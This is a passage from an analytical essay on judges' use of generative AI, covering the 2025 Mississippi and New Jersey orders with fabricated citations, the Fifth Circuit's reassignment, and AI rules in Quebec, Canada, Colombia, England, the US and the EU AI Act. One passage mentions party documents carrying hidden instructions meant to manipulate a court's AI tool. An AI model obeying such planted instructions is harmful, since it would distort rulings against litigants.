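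Later in August, after a hearing, Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the end of the case. His *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists the parties from the latest version of the complaint. The state appealed in September.

### The explanation Wingate gave the Senate

In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate and to Julien Neals, a New Jersey judge who had withdrawn a faulty opinion that July. According to the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, he asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI and called on them to put the original orders back on the docket.

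Wingate (2025) answered on October 21 in a letter to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which forwarded it. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the docket, and had entered nothing confidential. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but he said this early draft was docketed by mistake before any of this review. He blamed a lapse in human oversight. He said he had dealt with the clerk's conduct and now required a second clerk to review every draft independently. Printouts of all cited cases from the legal database Westlaw must also be attached to the final draft.

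Wingate explained how a faulty draft was released, but not where its errors came from. The 11 non-parties and four missing declarations could not have come from the docket. He also did not mention *Cousins*, a case that does not exist, and his account does not explain its citation well. The skipped review explains the first version, but the second appeared after the state had complained, when one would expect the closest checking. Either the replacement did not go through the standard review, or the review missed the nonexistent case. Wingate also wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, as opposed to errors in core legal reasoning, but a precedent is normally part of a court's legal reasoning.

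He also said, more respectably, that he removed the original because he feared people would cite it in future cases, particularly self-represented litigants. He added that the docket showed he had replaced the order, and that the clerk's office would keep a copy of the original under its retention rules.

The state had asked for much the same explanation in July and did not get one. Christina Frohock, a law professor whom Vance and Bose interviewed that month, said that a judge can demand explanations from a lawyer but not the other way round. She doubted that anyone would find out what had happened unless an appeal court insisted. In the end a senator insisted, which an ordinary litigant cannot arrange. Pressure from a senator is also an awkward way to hold judges to account, because a politician who questions a judge about a pending case on a divisive law can seem to be trying to influence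 the outcome, even if he asks only about the drafting.

### The Fifth Circuit's decision

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, heard the state's appeal on August 31, 2026. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that ten days earlier the court's clerk had told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether a different judge should take over. Rob McDuff, for the plaintiffs, accepted that the errors were serious but said AI had not told Wingate to grant the restraining order. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeal judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not influenced the decision.

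McDuff's answer is quite strong on the law, because whether House Bill 1193 is too vague depends mainly on its text, and Wingate ruled for the plaintiffs again a month later, after a hearing. It is weaker on the facts, because if a judge has read that three universities cancelled programmes, nobody can tell afterwards how much that contributed to his view that the harm was urgent. The same impression may also have influenced his later ruling.

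On October 22, 2026, the court vacated the preliminary injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion called the proceedings a "botch job" and found that, besides the fabrications, Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, notes that the court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The court relied on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose, so it did not need to decide whether a party may inspect a judge's use of AI.

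Appeals courts rarely reassign a case to a new judge. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for doing so, and the panel found that Wingate's conduct met both. Under the first, the court considers whether the original judge could put the mistaken findings out of his mind, whether a new judge would better preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the change would waste too much work. Under the second, it considers whether a reasonable observer might question the judge's impartiality.

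Smith suggested that Wingate, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. Accusing the judge of this is very different from accusing the AI. If Perplexity made up the facts and nobody read the draft, the errors are evidence of carelessness but only weak evidence of bias. Wingate's conduct after the state complained is a better ground for reassignment, because he himself chose to issue a backdated replacement and refused to restore the original. The panel's third member, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case, so only two of the three judges endorsed the criticism.

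Reassignment gives both sides a judge with no stake in defending the July order. But only a party who reaches an appeal can get it, and it does not reveal how the errors arose. Restraining orders generally cannot be appealed, so the Fifth Circuit considered this one only because the state had appealed the later injunction. Reassignment also burdens the teachers and students, who did not write the order or resist its correction. They now have to start again with a judge who is new to the case, though they might have lost the injunction on the law anyway.

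Arrington wrote the next day that the state could enforce the law again. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers gave a more precise account in the Associated Press story *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (ABC News, 2026). The plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published reports of a petition or any step by the new judge. If nobody filed a petition, the law is probably in force.

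### Judge Neals's withdrawn opinion

On June 30, 2025, Neals refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit in which shareholders accused CorMedix, a drug company, of misleading investors. Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, wrote to him on July 22 about a series of errors in the opinion, and Neals withdrew it the next day, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Grassley (2025) says Neals had attributed statements to the defendants that they said they never made, credited quotations to decisions that do not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of some of the cited cases.

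Lichtman did not mention AI and did not need to, because a lawyer could confirm the errors by checking the opinion against the cited decisions and the client's statements. This takes longer than noticing a name that does not belong among the plaintiffs, because the cases were real and someone had to read them. His letter came 22 days after the opinion, whereas the state of Mississippi took two days to respond.

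In his own letter to the Administrative Office, Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research and that chambers had released the opinion in error. FedScoop quotes him as saying that the intern acted "without authorization, without disclosure" and against the policies of both the chambers and the law school. A rule requiring judges to tell the parties about AI use would not have helped here if Neals did not know about it.

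Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals filed a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the case. The unchanged result is weak evidence that the errors were harmless, because the judge checking the conclusion had already reached it once. Still, he withdrew the faulty opinion outright and took about a month to file the new one, while Wingate replaced his order three days after issuing it.

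Neals also banned his staff from using AI in research and drafting. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) quotes judges and law professors who consider such bans an overreaction. A ban can also make AI-assisted orders harder to contest. The intern was already breaking a policy, and someone who breaks a ban has good reason to leave no trace of what the AI wrote.

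### Whether ordinary review was enough

These two cases support the view that courts need no special procedure for AI. Opposing lawyers found the errors by reading published orders, and both judges acted within a day of hearing about them. Nobody had to prove that AI was involved or see any prompts. When Wingate refused to go further, an appeals court took the case away from him. A defender of the stated-reasons approach could say that the adversarial process worked, and that a false quotation is just as objectionable from a clerk as from a chatbot.

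But the process worked this well because the conditions were unusually good. The state had a legal department that knew the complaint and the statute, and could see in minutes that the order did not match them. The state's lawyers also attached a copy of the original order to a later motion. Smith called the court "lucky" that they had, since Wingate had taken the order out of public view. This is slightly overstated, because the clerk's office had kept a copy that the appeals court could presumably have requested, though someone would have had to know that it existed and why it mattered.

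Subtler errors would have been much harder to catch. Suppose the order had named the right parties and cited a real declaration, in which a lecturer said she was afraid she would have to drop a topic from her course. Suppose it had correctly described everything else in the declaration but stated that her university had told her to drop the topic, which would be far better evidence of harm. The state's lawyers might have found the error by rereading the declaration, but they would have had less reason to reread it because nothing else in the order looked wrong. If they had objected, Wingate could have called it a fair reading of the evidence.

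A tenant defending an eviction without a lawyer would spot a wrong name or a false statement about herself in such an order. She would probably not look up a 1974 precedent, and if she searched for it and found nothing, she might well assume she had searched badly. She may not know that she can file a motion to correct an order. If the court replaced the order with another bearing the same date, she could prove the change only if she had saved the first one. A reporter is also unlikely to check her judge's citations.

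Even the well-equipped parties in Mississippi did not get every error corrected. *Cousins* stayed in the replacement order, although Vance and Bose had questioned it in print within days. The known cases are also a poor guide to how often review succeeds, because they leave out orders with plausible errors that nobody noticed.

### The records an assistant in chambers should keep

Better records could have prevented most of what went wrong in Mississippi, or at least made it quick to repair. An AI assistant for judges could keep the versions of each order, the source of each factual or legal claim, and a log of corrections.

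The assistant should save each draft with its status, and the filing system should reject any draft not marked as reviewed. This would have stopped the July 20 order. If a filed order is later corrected, the original should stay on the docket with "superseded" on every page and a link to the replacement. The replacement should carry its true date and the word "corrected". Self-represented litigants who found the old version would then know not to cite it, which addresses Wingate's worry better than removing the original does. Wingate wrote that no policy applied to marking corrected opinions, so courts would need to adopt one.

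Courts can keep superseded orders public without compromising the secrecy of their deliberations, because a filed order has already bound the parties. The July 20 order stopped Mississippi from enforcing its law for three days.

The AI assistant should attach a source to each claim as it drafts, and separate software should check that the source supports the claim. Wingate's new rule about printing cases does part of this, but only for case law.

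| Item in the July order | Record to check it against | Would printing every cited case catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven plaintiffs and two defendants | The current complaint | No |
| Four phrases in quotation marks | The text of House Bill 1193 | No |
| Declarations from four people | The docket | No |
| Cancelled programmes at three universities | The complaint and the evidence | No |
| *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* | A case-law database | Yes |

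His second reviewer could catch the other items, but only by looking each one up. Software can do most of these checks reliably, since a quotation either appears in the statute or does not. It is less reliable at judging whether a source supports a claim, so it might not flag the lecturer's declaration. A link to the exact paragraph would at least let the state's lawyers, or a self-represented litigant, quickly compare the claim with its source.

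**Corrections.** For each change after filing, the log should give the old wording, the new wording, the reason, who raised the problem and who approved the fix. It should also record what else the chambers checked. One invented declaration is good evidence that other parts of the same draft are unreliable, so chambers that confirm a fabrication should recheck every source in the order. That check would have found *Cousins* in July 2025. The parties should receive the log with the corrected order, because they need to know whether the judge reconsidered the result without the invented facts that had supported it, or only deleted them.

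Drafts and prompts could stay under seal for a reviewing court. The state would still have had nearly everything it asked for on July 28, but not an account of how the errors arose.

Wingate's clerk and Neals's intern both used outside programs, which an assistant in chambers cannot log. Courts should therefore run the source check on the final text of every order when it is filed. This would catch an invented witness even if the clerk never admitted to using AI.

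## Quebec's rules for judges, compared with courts that require or permit disclosure

On September 4, 2026, Quebec's courts published joint guidelines that limit judges to a few minor uses of generative AI and do not require them to tell the parties about those uses. In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted AI as a support for judges but required them to be open about using it. Court policies in England and the United States mostly leave disclosure to the judge.

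### What Quebec judges may do with AI

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment cited cases that do not exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* describes the case as a commercial fraud dispute that ended in a judgment of more than $120 million. The defendants have appealed, alleging that it relies on fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. The courts were already working on rules, and CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the episode made the work more urgent.

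The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) acknowledges that several judges were using AI personally by 2024, without any oversight. The court responded with a supervised pilot. The court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* limited AI in the pilot to tasks identified in advance and ruled out automating legal reasoning.

The province's four chief judges signed the joint guidelines on August 31. The ten-page text, Tribunaux québécois' *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, covers judges of the two higher courts (the Superior Court and the Court of Appeal) as well as municipal judges and those of the Court of Québec. Judges may consider using generative AI for:

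- correcting, revising, rephrasing or translating text they have written, except draft judgments
- administrative tasks unconnected with judicial reasoning
- putting facts they have already identified into chronological order
- summarising testimony, a document or a series of events in strictly descriptive terms
- finding information in a specified document, as opposed to searching the web.

The guidelines advise judges not to use AI to do legal reasoning, analyse facts, weigh evidence or credibility, decide the outcome, or draft any of the analysis or orders in a judgment. They also advise judges not to ask AI for outside information that could influence a decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate that information.

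Judges who use AI for a permitted purpose must check everything it produces against the original document, recording or transcript. They may not enter confidential or identifying data, drafts of judgments, or notes on a pending case. They must also inspect documents from the parties for hidden instructions that could manipulate the AI. A judge who is in doubt should not use AI.

The exception for draft judgments makes the guidelines much stricter. If Judge Richeri in Esquel had written point IV himself and only asked a chatbot to tidy it, he would still have gone against Quebec's guidelines. Yet a Quebec judgment can apparently still include AI-written text, because a judge may use an AI descriptive summary as the basis for the descriptive part of a text, after checking it fully and adopting it as their own.

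### Can a summary avoid deciding what matters?

The guidelines distinguish descriptive from normative selection. In descriptive selection, the AI restates what someone said or wrote, and in what order, in a way the judge can check against the source. Normative selection means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible, which only the judge may do.

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer interviewed in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), considers this distinction unworkable. He accepts that only judges should judge, but points out that AI is especially good at finding inconsistencies, and the guidelines do not let judges use it for that. He also asks what a judge could give the AI once notes, confidential information and unverified documents are excluded. The guidelines do not explain how to verify a party's document, and according to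 their own checklist, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories.

A deeper problem with the distinction is that a summary has to leave something out, and the AI in effect treats whatever it omits as unimportant. If it reduces two hours of testimony to a page, it might drop a witness's remark that the street was dark. The judge could confirm every sentence on the page and still miss the omission unless they also went through the whole testimony. The distinction is still useful for statements that appear in a summary. In the tenancy example, a judge who followed the guidelines would have had to compare the date of the tenant's notice with her emails and would have found that the date was wrong.

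That judge probably could not have used the assistant, because the emails identified the tenant and her landlord. Such limits are the best defence of Quebec's silence on disclosure, because the parties have no need to know about AI use if judges use it only to correct the grammar of a speech or plan a meeting. But this defence depends on judges following the guidelines, which the parties cannot check.

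### Who enforces the Quebec guidelines?

The guidelines name no body to enforce them and set no penalty. The courts' press release, Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describes them as recommendations but also promises that the courts will regulate AI use rigorously. The guidelines are also inconsistent, since they list certain uses under "not recommended" and then state that judges must not use AI for them.

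An optional checklist at the end comes closest to addressing disclosure. It prompts judges to consider whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the AI and kept a record of it, and whether a "hypothetical disclosure" of the planned use would harm public confidence. These are good questions, but judges answer them privately, and the checklist is expressly non-binding.

A party who suspects a breach therefore has to rely on the ordinary remedies, such as an appeal or a complaint to the body that disciplines the judge. That body is the Canadian Judicial Council for the two higher courts and the Conseil de la magistrature du Québec for the others. Both remedies are difficult to pursue without evidence of what the judge did. The guidelines do help in one respect, because they make judges fully responsible for their facts and citations and do not let them blame the tool.

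In April 2026, the Cour supérieure du Québec annulled an arbitrator's decision that relied on case law and scholarship that do not exist (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*). The court annulled it because relying on fake authorities had undermined the integrity of the process. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the sources seemed to come from AI, but that the court did not have to decide whether using AI was itself a ground for annulment. Arbitration has its own rules on annulment, so the case is only a rough guide to what would happen to a judgment. It does suggest that a party in Quebec can successfully challenge a decision when the error is visible in it, whether or not there is a rule on AI.

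The guidelines also apply only to judges and do not mention law clerks. In both American cases from 2025, a junior member of the judge's staff had used the AI.

### Canada's national guidelines

The Canadian Judicial Council published new national guidelines on AI on October 20, 2026, replacing its 2024 edition. They cover federally appointed judges, including those of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal, so these judges now have two sets of advice. Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, explains that the Council sorts uses into three categories, permitted, limited and prohibited. Judges may use AI to improve the form of text they have written and to produce summaries that they then check. Limited uses, which require independent verification, include finding inconsistencies in the evidence, identifying the usual range of sentences or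 damages, and translating preliminary reasons. Judges may not put court documents into tools that the court does not control, or use AI to settle questions of law or fact.

The national guidelines and Quebec's conflict on some points. For example, the national guidelines allow a Superior Court judge to ask a court-approved AI tool to find contradictions between two witnesses, provided the judge verifies the result, but doing so goes against Quebec's. Neither text sets a penalty, so a cautious judge will probably follow the stricter one.

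Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the national guidelines will not typically require judges to disclose their own use of AI, any more than their use of law clerks, translation software or spelling checkers. Courts, however, must be open about which AI systems they use, what the systems do and how the court evaluated them. A litigant would therefore learn that the local court has a summarising tool, but not whether the judge used it in her case.

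### Colombia's duty to disclose

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Corte Constitucional reviewed the decision of a judge who had consulted ChatGPT about an autistic boy's medical costs. The court let the decision stand because ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, but found that he had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility, even though his judgment reproduced the chat.

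Under the ruling, transparency requires a judge to make clear that they used AI, what they used it for and where its results appear, so that the people affected can respond. Responsibility requires the judge to be able to explain where the information came from, why AI was needed and how they verified the output. A printed chat meets only some of these requirements, because the boy's mother could not learn from it whether the judge had checked the answers or how much weight he had given them.

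The court ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers the courts, to circulate the ruling to every judicial office. The council published a plain-language guide to the ruling and, in December 2024, adopted national guidelines on AI in the courts.

The Colombian approach gives parties much stronger grounds for a challenge than Quebec's, but its remedy is uncertain. The judge broke two of his duties, yet the judgment stood. That was reasonable if he had reached his decision before using AI. A party who wants to overturn a judgment over similar breaches would seemingly have to show that AI influenced the decision, and much of the evidence for that would come from the judge.

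### A voluntary account in an English tax case

In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), Christopher McNall, a judge in England's tax tribunal, volunteered that he had used AI to produce his decision. He was ruling on a procedural application about the disclosure of documents. He decided it from the written submissions, without hearing witnesses, and thought this made it suitable for AI. He used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research, and he wrote that he had evaluated the arguments entirely himself.

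McNall acknowledged that English judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. The judiciary revised its AI guidance later that year without adding a general duty to disclose. *Judicial AI Guidance Update Shows Caution Still Prevails* (Savill, Vandercruyssen and Evans, 2025) describes the revision as another cautious step.

McNall's statement is a good model in some ways. It names the tool and the task, and it rules out the uses that would have worried the parties most. The parties could also compare his account of their arguments with what they had submitted. But they learned about the summaries only when they received the decision, and they did not see the summaries themselves, so they had to trust him that they were accurate. That is probably enough for a procedural application, but it would be much less satisfactory in a case that depended on a long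 record of evidence.

A judge who volunteers a public explanation of his use of AI has probably thought about it carefully, so he may not be typical of judges who use it. Parties have more to fear from judges who would not think of mentioning it.

### Discretion in American courts

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent interim guidance to federal courts at the end of July 2025, days after the faulty order in Mississippi. The guidance permits judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and recommends that they verify all AI output. The Office also asks them to consider whether to disclose their use, so a judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has complied. It encourages each court to adopt its own policy.

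New York's state courts adopted an interim policy in October 2025 that restricts how judges and staff use AI but imposes no general duty to tell the parties about that use. Judges and staff may use only approved AI products and must take training first. They may not enter confidential information or any document filed in court, even a publicly available one, into a public AI system. Unlike Quebec's guidelines, the policy covers staff as well as judges, so it would have applied to someone in the position of Judge Neals's intern.

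| | Permitted tasks | Notice to parties | Timing of notice | Access to outputs | Remedy for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec (2026) | Minor language, administrative and descriptive tasks | Not required | None set | None | None specified; appeal or complaint |
| Canada, national (2026) | Drafting help and checked summaries; riskier tasks with verification | Not generally required from judges; courts must be open about their systems | None set for individual cases | None | None specified; appeal or complaint |
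| Colombia, T-323 (2024) | Support that does not replace the judge's reasoning | Required | No fixed deadline | The judge must show where AI results appear | Judgment stands if AI did not replace the judge |
| England, *VP Evans* (2025) | Summaries of documents | Voluntary | In the decision | None | Ordinary appeal |
| US federal courts (2025) | Broad, except core judicial functions | The judge considers it | Left to the judge | None required | Ordinary appeal or complaint |
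| New York (2025) | Tasks suited to approved tools | No general duty | None set | None required | Ordinary appeal; internal discipline |

### The case for disclosure

The basic argument for disclosure is that nobody can challenge an influence they do not know about. The defendants in the Quebec fraud case could search for the cited decisions and find them missing. If an AI research tool had instead given the judge three real cases and left out a fourth that favoured the defendants, the judgment would have looked normal. If the defendants had known that the judge relied on the tool, they would have had a reason to repeat the search and could have shown the appeal court the omitted case.

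*Towards Transparency*, a column on the Canadian legal website Slaw, also raises the concern that developers may give a legal research tool hidden instructions about which precedents to favour and which details to emphasise. A judge who uses the tool may absorb those choices without noticing. A party who knows which tool the judge used can at least ask whether the developer's choices affected the result.

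The column proposes a public register of AI use in Canadian courts, modelled on a federal government register that has 409 entries. An independent body such as a university could run it, courts would contribute voluntarily, and chief justices would collect information about individual judges' use. The tenant could not use the register to find out what happened in her case, but it could help lawyers notice if several courts were using the same summarising tool and that tool kept misreading email chains. Secrecy of deliberation is not a reason to oppose the register, because it would not reveal a judge's thinking in a particular case.

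Disclosure may also make judges more careful. A judge who has to write "I checked every date against the exhibits" might feel some pressure to check them, though a hurried judge could write the sentence without checking.

### The case against disclosure

Opponents of disclosure worry about satellite litigation, meaning side disputes about how the judge used AI instead of about the case itself. A losing party has an incentive to start one. If a judge discloses that AI summarised the exhibits, the party can ask for the summary, then the prompt, then the earlier versions, and cite each refusal as another ground of appeal. In the Esquel case, such a dispute over one leftover line occupied the courts for months, and Payalef's original objections to his conviction were still undecided at the end.

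Disclosure may also carry a stigma. Parties may trust a judgment less once they learn that AI played any part in it, so judges may hide their use or give up useful tools. Curran similarly argues, in a submission to a law reform inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria, that mandatory disclosure by lawyers and parties could stifle beneficial uses. Because some litigants may stay silent, a proposal published by Law360 Canada would require disclosure but promise that the court will not hold it against the party. Courts could protect judges in a similar way, with a rule that a permitted and disclosed use of AI is never in itself a ground of appeal, so a party would still have to point to an error. This would also remove much of the incentive for satellite litigation.

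The *Slaw* column argues that nobody knows whether disclosure would have a chilling effect on judges' use of AI, and that discouraging risky uses would be no loss. The second point is persuasive only if disclosure discourages risky uses more than safe ones. A conscientious judge might stop using AI to check a chronology to avoid trouble, while a careless judge keeps using AI without disclosing it.

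The objection about boilerplate is harder to answer. Language models are now part of ordinary search engines, word processors and legal databases. If judges had to disclose every use, nearly every judgment would contain the same sentence, such as "The court used tools that include AI", and readers would learn to skip it. The Canadian Judicial Council's comparison with spelling checkers makes sense for these uses. It works less well for a summary of the evidence, which gives the judge facts that a spelling checker does not, such as when the tenant complained.

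A duty based on the task would avoid most of the boilerplate. Judges would give notice when AI summarised evidence or arguments, found the law they relied on, or drafted reasons, but not when it only corrected grammar or formatting. I think the strongest objection to this duty is that a clerk's bench memo can contain the same mistakes, and courts do not show it to the parties. If a wrong date from a clerk is just as harmful as one from AI, it seems arbitrary to disclose only the AI's work.

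One reply is that a judge can learn over time how far to trust a clerk's work, but a company may change its software without telling the court. A better reply is that courts could also share more of the clerks' work, at least when it only describes the record. Many trial courts in California already post tentative rulings before a hearing so that the parties can argue against them, and these rulings reveal far more of the judge's thinking than a list of dates would.

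### What a useful notice would say

Quebec's distinction between describing and judging could help courts decide which AI output to disclose, although the guidelines do not use it for that. A descriptive summary contains no view about who should win, so a court can show it to the parties without revealing much of the judge's deliberation. It might reveal some if the judge chose which facts to include, but the court can reduce this risk by having the AI cover every document in the file.

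Suppose the tenant's hearing is on June 16, and on June 2 the court uses an AI assistant to make a timeline of all the exhibits. The same day, it sends both sides the timeline with this notice:

> The court used an AI assistant to make the attached timeline of the documents in your case. The judge has not decided your case and will read the timeline before doing so. The timeline may contain mistakes. Each line shows the page it came from. If a date or fact is wrong, or something is missing, tell the court by June 12 or at the hearing on June 16. You do not need a lawyer to do this.

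The timeline includes these lines:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Tenant finds mould | Claim form, page 2 |
| April 2 | Tenant notifies landlord | Exhibit C, page 1 |

The tenant remembers writing to the landlord in early March. She turns to Exhibit C, sees that page 1 is the landlord's reply, and finds her own email of March 4 on page 2. She tells the court, which corrects the line and informs the landlord. Her notice now falls within the time the lease allows. She only had to recognise that a date was wrong, which she could do without knowing that the deadline would decide her case or anything about how the assistant works.

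A statement like McNall's, that the judge had used AI to summarise the documents and had checked the summaries, would have helped her much less. It would have given her a reason to ask for the summary but no right to see it, and it might have falsely reassured her.

The timing matters as much as the wording. If she had received the timeline with the judgment, she could still have found the mistake, but to correct it she would have had to appeal and persuade the appeal court that the date affected the result. If she had received it after the appeal deadline, it would probably have been useless. When a judge uses AI to summarise evidence after the hearing, the court should therefore send the output to the parties before the judge decides and give them a short time to respond.

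The court would have to limit this process. Each side could send one page of corrections, each with a page reference, but could not reargue the case or demand the judge's prompts. Even this would take a lot of work in a dispute with thousands of exhibits, and a landlord with a lawyer would probably check the timeline more thoroughly than a tenant without one. Court staff could reduce that gap by going through the dates with self-represented litigants at the start of the hearing, which would have taken a few minutes in the tenant's case.

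## The European Union's right to an explanation of decisions made with AI

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made about them with the help of AI. The right covers certain court decisions and does not leave the matter to the judge's discretion, as most policies in Canada, England and the United States do. But it applies only if the judge's software is legally classified as "high-risk", and a tool that gets the tenant's notice date wrong may not be. An older right in data-protection law rarely applies when a human judge decides, although a 2025 ruling set a demanding standard for explanations under it.

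### Which court tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts, and systems used in a similar way in arbitration and other alternatives to court. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, excludes purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments.

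The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, explain how the Commission reads this list. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the guidelines, a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider, the company behind it, describes in its instructions, terms and marketing, whether or not a human stays in charge. A general chatbot also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude uses such as judging. If the provider has clearly excluded use in courts and a judge uses the chatbot anyway, the legal position is uncertain. A user who changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties, but it is unclear whether a judge does so just by pasting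 in a case file.

Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems because they do not materially influence decisions. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its assessment and register the system. Systems that profile people, for example by predicting whether someone will reoffend, never qualify. The Commission reads the exemptions narrowly. Preparatory work can include referring to the relevant law but not evaluating the particular case, and a provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a drafting tool into modules that look harmless individually.

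The draft guidelines apply these rules to a range of court tools:

| What the tool does for a judge | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the reasons for a judgment | Yes | It helps interpret the facts and apply the law |
| Analyses the facts of a case and suggests precedents | Yes | It influences how the judge applies the law |
| Summarises or selects the key arguments from a transcript | Possibly | It does more than record what people said |
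| Builds a chronology from the evidence | No | It only organises the material |
| Transcribes a hearing | No | It only records |
| Improves the style of a finished judgment | No | It improves completed human work |
| Checks a draft judgment for facts it does not address | No | It improves completed human work, provided it does not suggest the answers |

The chronology is the entry whose classification is doubtful. A line such as "April 2: email from landlord, Exhibit C, page 1" only organises the evidence, but "April 2: tenant notifies landlord" treats an email as the notice that the lease requires. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission accepts that a system helps to interpret facts when it assigns a meaning or resolves an ambiguity. The same software could therefore belong in either category depending on how it words each line, but the provider has to classify the software before it has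 written any lines.

In the Commission's defence, a provider has to classify its product before selling it and cannot know which date will decide a future case. If every tool whose mistakes could change a judgment were high-risk, document scanners would be too. But the riskiest output for the tenant, a plain list of dates that looks too simple to be wrong, gets the least regulation as a result.

### What the Act requires, and from when

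The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the deployer, here the court, can interpret its output, and must supply instructions for use (Article 13). People must be able to oversee the system while it operates (Article 14), and it must automatically log events (Article 12). The court must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs for at least six months (Article 26). It must also tell individuals when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

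This last duty is the most useful one for a litigant. The logs are less helpful than they sound, because the Act gives litigants no right to see them, and a log could show that the judge generated a summary on a certain day but not what the summary said.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the systems in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment postponed the three sections of the Act that contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers.

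The right to an explanation, in Article 86 of the AI Act, has formally applied since August 2026. The consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page shows that it is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, separate from the high-risk rules that were postponed until December 2027. Whether anyone can use it yet is doubtful. A litigant could argue that Annex III already lists the software her judge used, and that legislators did not postpone Article 86 when they postponed the other rules. A court could answer that no listed system is high-risk until the classification rules apply. The court's argument seems slightly better, because the exemptions in Article 6(3) are also postponed, and it would be odd if the right were broader before December 2027 than after it.

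The Act will generally not apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The relevant date is when the provider sold the first copy of the system, so a court could buy an assistant in 2028 that first went on sale in 2027 and have until 2030 to comply. The provider might lose this grace period if it replaced the underlying language model, as AI companies often do, but the amendment does not settle whether that is a significant change.

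### What Article 86 would give the tenant

Suppose the tenant brings her case in an EU country after all these duties have taken effect, and the judge uses a newly released assistant to summarise the evidence. As before, the summary misdates her notice as April 2, and the judgment does not mention the date.

Her rights depend first on whether the provider classifies the assistant as high-risk. If it only lists what each exhibit contains, it is probably not high-risk, and she gets neither notice nor an explanation under the Act. It probably is high-risk if it also picks out the points that matter to the dispute. In this example, the provider has classified it as high-risk and the court has told her about it.

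Article 86 covers a decision that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of the system, if it has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated. Metikoš (2024), in *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems*, thinks it very likely that the right covers judicial systems, because their output can contribute to a binding verdict. But the judge could reply that he based his decision on the exhibits and used the summary only to locate passages in them. He might sincerely believe this, and the tenant would need to see the summary to prove him wrong. Courts could avoid this problem by presuming that a judge who read an AI summary relied on it.

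The court must give the explanation, since it is the deployer. This makes sense because the company that made the assistant knows nothing about her case. But an explanation given after the judgment may contain reasons that the judgment does not, and it is unclear whether she could appeal against those. If the court refused to explain, she would probably have to ask another court for help, because the Act does not let its supervisory authorities interfere with courts' judicial work.

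She is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Metikoš attributes a more specific duty to Article 86, to disclose the "main parameters" and "related input data", but the text in force mentions neither. A court could comply in a helpful way:

> The judge used an AI assistant to summarise the exhibits. Relying on that summary, the court found that you notified the landlord on April 2, more than 30 days after you discovered the mould.

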